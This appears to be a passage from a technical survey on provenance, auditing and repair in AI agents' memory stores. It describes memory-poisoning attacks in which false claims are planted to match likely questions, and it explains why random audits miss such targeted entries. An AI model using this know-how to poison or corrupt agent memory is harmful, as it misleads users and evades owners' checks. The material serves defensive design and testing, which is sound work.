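A store can record links by logging everything the agent had in front of it. *MAP-Graph* (2026) does this for memories that agents write from messages. Each new memory inherits the identifiers of the memories the agent had retrieved and the sources it could see, so the system can later lower its trust in everything descended from a poisoned source. Such a log is easy to keep but includes sources that had no effect on the note. If the note's trust label also depended on all of them, the store could become nearly unusable, as Zhan and colleagues found. The survey separates established support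 from "candidate" links, which show only that text may have flowed from a source into a claim. A store could use the support links to justify a claim and both kinds to decide what to recheck.

### Three checks on a reference

Before storing a claim with a reference, the agent can check that the source exists, supports the claim, and is appropriate for that kind of claim.

A program can do the first check by opening the address, saving a copy and searching it for the quoted passage. This catches invented sources and dead links, but little else. The models tested in *OpenBioRQ* cited only real papers, but sometimes the wrong ones.

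Deciding whether the passage supports the claim takes judgement, and automatic judges are unreliable. The two that Goyal and colleagues used disagreed about more than a fifth of the claims. A store could accept a claim when two judges agree that the passage supports it, and otherwise send the claim to a person or keep only the quotation. The judges should be given the original passage, not the agent's summary, which may already contain the mistake.

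The suitability of a source depends on what the agent wants to store:

| Kind of claim | What a forum post can justify | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One user's experience | A report in that user's name, with the software version | A test on the same version |
| A library's default setting | A value to check | Running the library, or its manual for that version |
| The agent's user's preference or permission | Nothing | The user's own statement |

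A claim that fails the suitability check can still be stored as a report from a named source. "ChrisG reported a two-minute limit" is accurate even if the limit has changed, and a later reader can see from the wording how much the source can support. Kwon's agents mostly discounted hedged claims, which suggests that keeping such wording would help. But no study has tested the three checks together, and the database audits didn't establish that requiring references makes claims more accurate.

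### Counting origins instead of repetitions

Language models give extra weight to repeated claims, so the store should work out how many separate origins a claim has before the model sees it. He and Yu (2026), in *Stored Is Not Supported*, give a rule for this. Let *R(u)* be the set of accepted original sources that item *u* ultimately rests on. Two items *u* and *v* are independent only if

$$R(u) \neq \varnothing, \quad R(v) \neq \varnothing \quad\text{and}\quad R(u) \cap R(v) = \varnothing$$

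Items count as separate sources only if each has at least one accepted origin and they have no origins in common. Suppose a store holds four items that agree axios has no default timeout: the project's README, ChrisG's answer, a blog post that cites the answer, and the agent's summary of the post. ChrisG found the value in the README, so all four have the same origin and count as one source. If the agent runs axios and it doesn't time out, that result counts as a second source.

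The rule works only if the store has a record of the copying. If the blog's author had copied ChrisG's answer without a link, the blog would look like a new origin. Dong and colleagues' methods look for shared mistakes, which could expose some hidden copying, but they need many claims from each source. It is therefore safer to treat two web pages with no known origin as possibly one source, especially for a decision that is hard to reverse.

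### When a source changes or disappears

Correcting a fact does not correct the conclusions an agent has already drawn from it. Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, measured the effect with a simulated supply-chain assistant. The assistant received 24 facts, six of them false, about invented businesses, and saved its answers to yes-or-no questions about those facts. The researchers corrected each false fact 20 steps after it arrived. On later questions, the assistant was right 90.7% of the time if the outdated conclusion stayed in memory and 99.6% if they removed it.

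The links in each record let a program find the conclusions to review, but they don't show which ones are wrong. If A turns out to be false, a conclusion that requires A *and* B fails, but one that requires A *or* B still holds if B is true. With one of the two models, only 682 of 2,630 conclusions downstream of a correction (26%) needed repair.

A shortcut is to keep any item that still has another trusted source. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) checks for such independent support before undoing anything. Chae and colleagues point out that this check keeps an item if at least one of its inputs is unaffected, which is wrong for a conclusion that needs all of them. The record should therefore state which inputs are enough by themselves to establish the conclusion.

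Repair systems differ in what they do during the review. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) hides everything derived from the bad source, rebuilds what it can, and returns an item to use only after it passes validation. Hiding the items first roughly doubled the repair time, but if they weren't hidden, the agent could keep using them during the repair. Even when the system attempted every feasible repair, only 5.5% to 48.8% of the repairable items returned to use, depending on the benchmark and the type of change.

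*MemTX* (2026) revokes beliefs, sets summaries aside for rebuilding, and reverses an agent's actions where possible. It can only log actions that can't be reversed, such as a refund already sent. It also can't repair an item if nobody recorded how it was derived.

Missing links can do a lot of damage. When Zhao and colleagues deleted 1% of the links at random, 17.7% of the affected items stayed in use. One lost link can cut off everything beyond it. If a typical item sat at the end of a single chain of 19 links, the chance of losing at least one would be about the same:

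$$1 - 0.99^{19} \approx 17.4\%$$

In Chae and colleagues' results, missing links seem to do much less harm. They asked a language model to record only the memories that materially supported each conclusion. For the longest chains of reasoning, these links led to only about half of the downstream conclusions but to at least 95% of the wrong ones. The two results are compatible because Zhao and colleagues removed links at random and counted every affected item, including those that were still correct. When Chae and colleagues chose the same number of links at random, repair reached only about two-thirds of the wrong conclusions. A store can therefore omit some links, but only if it keeps those to the memories that materially supported each conclusion.

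One model used about 100,000 tokens (pieces of text) per run to choose the links, which saved about 2,500 tokens in repairs. The benefit was also smaller on questions that require looking up one fact after another, where almost every link matters.

A store that watches only its cited sources can also miss changes. *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a year of a person's email, calendar and other records, from which an assistant worked out facts such as the person's "important contacts". A new meeting can add someone to that list without changing any record the assistant cited. A memory that tracked only cited records and the definitions it had used missed 16.9% of the changed items after revisions to the records. It missed 32.4% in the test where definitions changed, in which it detected the new definitions but missed later changes to the records or the date.

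Noticing a change is useful only if the system can then produce the right value. Xu and colleagues split accuracy on changed items into three parts:

$$\text{accuracy} = (1-m)\,r + m\,a$$

Here *m* is the share of changes the memory misses, *r* is its accuracy on the items it recalculates, and *a* is its accuracy on the rest. Detecting more changes helps only if *r* is higher than *a*. After a definition changed, a memory that never detected the change was correct on 7.5% of the affected values. One that detected nearly every change and used a small language model to recalculate was correct on 6.7%. Exact programs got all of the recalculated values right. A store should therefore use a program for counts, dates and lists wherever it can, and save the program's rule with the result.

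### The timeout thread from admission to correction

Suppose an agent with such a store reads the axios thread in September 2019. It drafts three claims: axios has no default timeout, Node.js servers cut off a request after two minutes, and axios does the same. The thread attributes the two-minute limit only to Node.js, so the third claim fails the support check. The agent stores the other two as ChrisG's reports, with "web page" as the channel. It then adds its own note, which depends on both claims: "If a request stops after two minutes, change the server's timeout instead of axios's."

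Later, someone wrongly replies that axios itself times out after two minutes. The reply exists and clearly supports this claim, so the agent stores it as another report. This report conflicts with the README, so the store marks the question as disputed instead of automatically accepting the official documentation.

The agent can settle this dispute itself by running axios against a server that accepts a request and never responds. If axios is still waiting after three minutes, the two-minute claim is false for that version. The store then marks the claim as deprecated, records the test as the reason and keeps the reply.

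A user then asks why a program's requests stop after two minutes. An ordinary search leaves out the deprecated claim, even though it closely matches the question. The agent finds ChrisG's explanation and its own note, and can pass on the explanation with its source. Before the agent could change the server's settings because of the forum post, a gate like Louck's would require the user's approval or independent trusted support.

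In October 2019, Node.js 13 removes the two-minute limit. Nothing in the thread changes, so the store has to connect the new release note with existing claims about Node.js timeouts. It then marks the old claim as expired from version 13 but still correct for version 12. The axios claim doesn't depend on the server, so it stays current. The agent's note depends on both claims, so the store hides it until the agent rewrites it as "On Node.js 12 or earlier, check the server's two-minute limit. On later versions, look for another cause."

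The store's action log shows which projects the agent changed because of the old note. Someone still has to revisit those projects, since correcting the note doesn't restore their settings.

If ChrisG had deleted the answer instead, the README and the test would still have supported the axios claim. The Node.js claim would have needed a new source, though deleting the post wouldn't have made the claim false.

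The hardest step is connecting the release note with the right claims. Zhou and colleagues' simulated store used tidy keys to do this, but the release note, the thread and the agent's note may all describe the timeout in different words. If the store misses the connection, every later step fails.

### What a clean sample of 300 claims can show

An audit gives the store's owner an error rate to track. Suppose someone draws 300 claims at random, checks them and finds no errors. The true error rate could still be above zero, so the useful figure is the highest rate at which a clean sample would still have a 5% chance:

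$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.99\%$$

If a sample of 300 claims contains no errors, the error rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. When no errors are found, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 claims without an error. One error in 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

The formula holds only if the checks are independent. Keseler and colleagues checked several facts about each gene, so they estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole genes with all their facts. That method fails when the sample has no errors, because every resample would also have none and the estimated range would be zero.

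An agent's errors may cluster even more, since misreading one page can make several notes wrong. If the 300 claims came from 60 pages, five per page, and misreading a page made all five wrong, the sample would amount to only 60 independent checks and the limit would be about 4.9%. Imperfect checking also raises the limit. If the checker noticed only 80% of errors, the limit would be 1.2% even with 300 independent claims.

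The owner should also record whether the audit tested support or truth.

### Why the average error rate misses an attack

The 1.6% of errors in Keseler's audit and the 1.2% of false text in Karunanidhi's attack are similar shares with very different consequences. The average error rate counts every stored claim equally, whereas the harm depends on which claims the agent uses. If claim *i* decides a share *qᵢ* of the agent's answers, and *eᵢ* is 1 when the claim is false and 0 otherwise, the share of answers that rest on a false claim is

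$$H = \sum_i q_i e_i$$

When errors are unrelated to how often the agent uses a claim, *H* is close to the average error rate. An error rate of 1.6% would then lower an accuracy of 0.850 to about 0.836. An attacker instead writes false claims to match likely questions, so those claims have a large *q*. In Karunanidhi's test, accuracy fell to 0.300.

The 0.836 figure is calculated, since Karunanidhi didn't run a comparison with scattered errors. A single scattered error can also be serious if it concerns a drug dose or a bank account.

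A random audit would probably have noticed an attack as broad as Karunanidhi's, which put 360 false exchanges among about 30,000. A sample of 300 would contain at least one of them about 97% of the time. But an attacker targeting one question might need only three false entries, and in a store of 30,000, the same audit would have about a 3% chance of drawing any of them. Even if the audit found nothing, the store could still contain almost 300 false entries, enough to target nearly 100 questions at three entries each.

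Sampling what the agent retrieves would give a better chance of finding false text. False text made up 20% of the retrieved items in Karunanidhi's test, so a sample of 20 retrieved items from different questions would include at least one false item about 99% of the time. The checker would still need outside evidence to recognise it. Sampling each channel separately would also help, because a combined sample could miss a few web pages among thousands of user messages.

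The owner can test how a new attack would affect the store, which neither kind of sampling measures, by planting false claims in a copy and comparing the agent's accuracy before and after, as Karunanidhi did. The owner should repeat the test with questions whose true answers come only from untrusted channels, since a defence that hides all untrusted text would otherwise look perfect.

### Where the comparison with curated databases breaks down

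Keseler's 1.6% error rate came from curators with doctorates who read published papers. Databases on well-studied organisms such as yeast and *E. coli* have collected hundreds of thousands of facts from more than 100,000 publications over many years. A single run of Karunanidhi's full benchmark sent 124,462 chat exchanges to memory without anyone reading them first. The 1.6% therefore shows what careful people can achieve and shouldn't be used to predict an agent's error rate.

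Curators also seldom face hostile text. They deal with ambiguous papers and confusing gene names, but few people gain from a false entry about a yeast enzyme. An agent's memory is more exposed, because anyone who sells a supplement or a software service may gain from a false recommendation in it. An agent also reads its own notes, so a wrong note can lead it to write more wrong notes, as in Chen's experiment.

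The agent has an advantage in other respects. Bell and Lord had to guess where database entries came from by searching for repeated sentences, while an agent's software can log the source whenever it saves a note. A biologist may need months to test a claim about a protein, but an agent can test a claim about a timeout in minutes. The owner of a private store can correct any note directly, while GenBank's users must wait for the original submitter.

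Curators' methods for recording sources, dates and disagreements carry over well to an agent's store because they don't depend on who writes the record. The meaning of a label such as "reviewed" depends on the reviewer, so putting it on notes that only the agent has checked would make them look more reliable than they are. Agreement among notes is also weaker evidence in an agent's store than in Wikidata, where different people can object, because the agent's notes may all come from one model.

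### Strict admission or informal knowledge

The case for strict admission is that an agent can't retrieve, summarise or act on a false claim that never entered the store. Cleaning up later depends on complete links and can lose good notes, as the low rebuild rates in *MEMOREPAIR* suggest. Filters that check only the text can't separate true claims from false ones, so an owner who wants to block plain lies has to restrict which sources the store accepts.

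That restriction also removes true answers that appear nowhere else. Karunanidhi estimates that the loss is proportional to the share of answers that come only through untrusted channels. If that share is 10%, a ranking that excludes those channels would leave the memory unable to answer about 10% of the questions it otherwise could. Nobody has measured that share for a typical programming agent.

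For facts about software, it seems better to keep forum posts as attributed reports, because the agent can often test them and an official manual may be out of date. Permissions and standing instructions should come only from the user. Details such as a supplier's bank account fall in between, since an outside document may be the only source but a mistake is expensive. The agent can store these details and ask the user to confirm them before making a payment.

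With this approach, informal reports still compete for the few places in a search result. Karunanidhi's proposal to reserve some places for them remains untested. Returning more results would make more room but can reduce accuracy. When the number of retrieved memories rose from 15 to 50, accuracy on questions that combined several conversations fell from 74.2% to 61.3%, because the model counted plausible but irrelevant items.

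### Two systems that keep similar records

He and Yu's design, published in September 2026, gives every item a type, such as an observed event, someone's report, an interpretation or a guess by the model, and limits how an item can change type. An authenticated message can become a report but never an observation, and a model's guess can become only a hypothesis. Before the agent makes a statement about itself or its user, another program checks that the statement has enough support, is still valid and is suitable for the person asking. If two supported claims conflict, the agent must disclose the disagreement or give no answer.

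The researchers tested these rules on 24 cases they had written themselves, 19 with an unsafe statement and five with a safe one. A simpler system that checked only source labels let through 18 of the 19 unsafe statements. The labels didn't show, for example, that several records had one origin or that a permission had expired. The typed rules let no unsafe statements through without a warning and allowed all five safe ones.

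The test shows that the program follows its rules in cases designed around them. It didn't include a language model or a search system, and extracting the right claims from ordinary sentences may be the hardest part. The rules cover only statements about the agent, its user and the people or organisations they deal with. They cover "The user asked for a 30-second timeout" but not "axios has no default timeout", which is general knowledge.

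Zep, a company that sells agent memory, describes a product with many of the same fields but gives no error rates (Zep, 2026). Zep says the product keeps each source word for word and links every extracted fact to all the sources that produced, repeated or contradicted it. It also records when a fact was true separately from when the system learned of it.

Zep's main example is a patient's penicillin allergy, which appears in a hospital record, a laboratory report and a chat with the patient. The software using the memory can accept a fact if any of its sources is verified, or only if all of them are. An allergy warning should appear even if only one source is verified, because missing it could be dangerous. A record that the patient has consented to a procedure should be accepted only if all its sources are verified. Having both rules is a useful addition to a single trust label, but the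 linked sources may not be independent of each other.

When someone deletes a source, Zep's software removes a fact only if no other source supports it. If the patient's chat is deleted, the allergy stays because the other two documents support it. According to Zep, the software doesn't rewrite summaries of people or things that other sources still mention, and it doesn't restore facts it has already marked as no longer valid. Deleting a poisoned document might therefore leave its claims in a summary, and it wouldn't restore a true fact that the document had overturned.

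Outside tests suggest that ordinary use of Zep doesn't remove most affected items. Zhao and colleagues tested six memory systems, and Zep had the lowest exposure but still left 70–74% of affected items available after a deletion and 88–89% after a change to a tool. They were comparing these systems with their own. They relied on each product's normal updates and searches, so they may not have called the deletion function that Zep describes.
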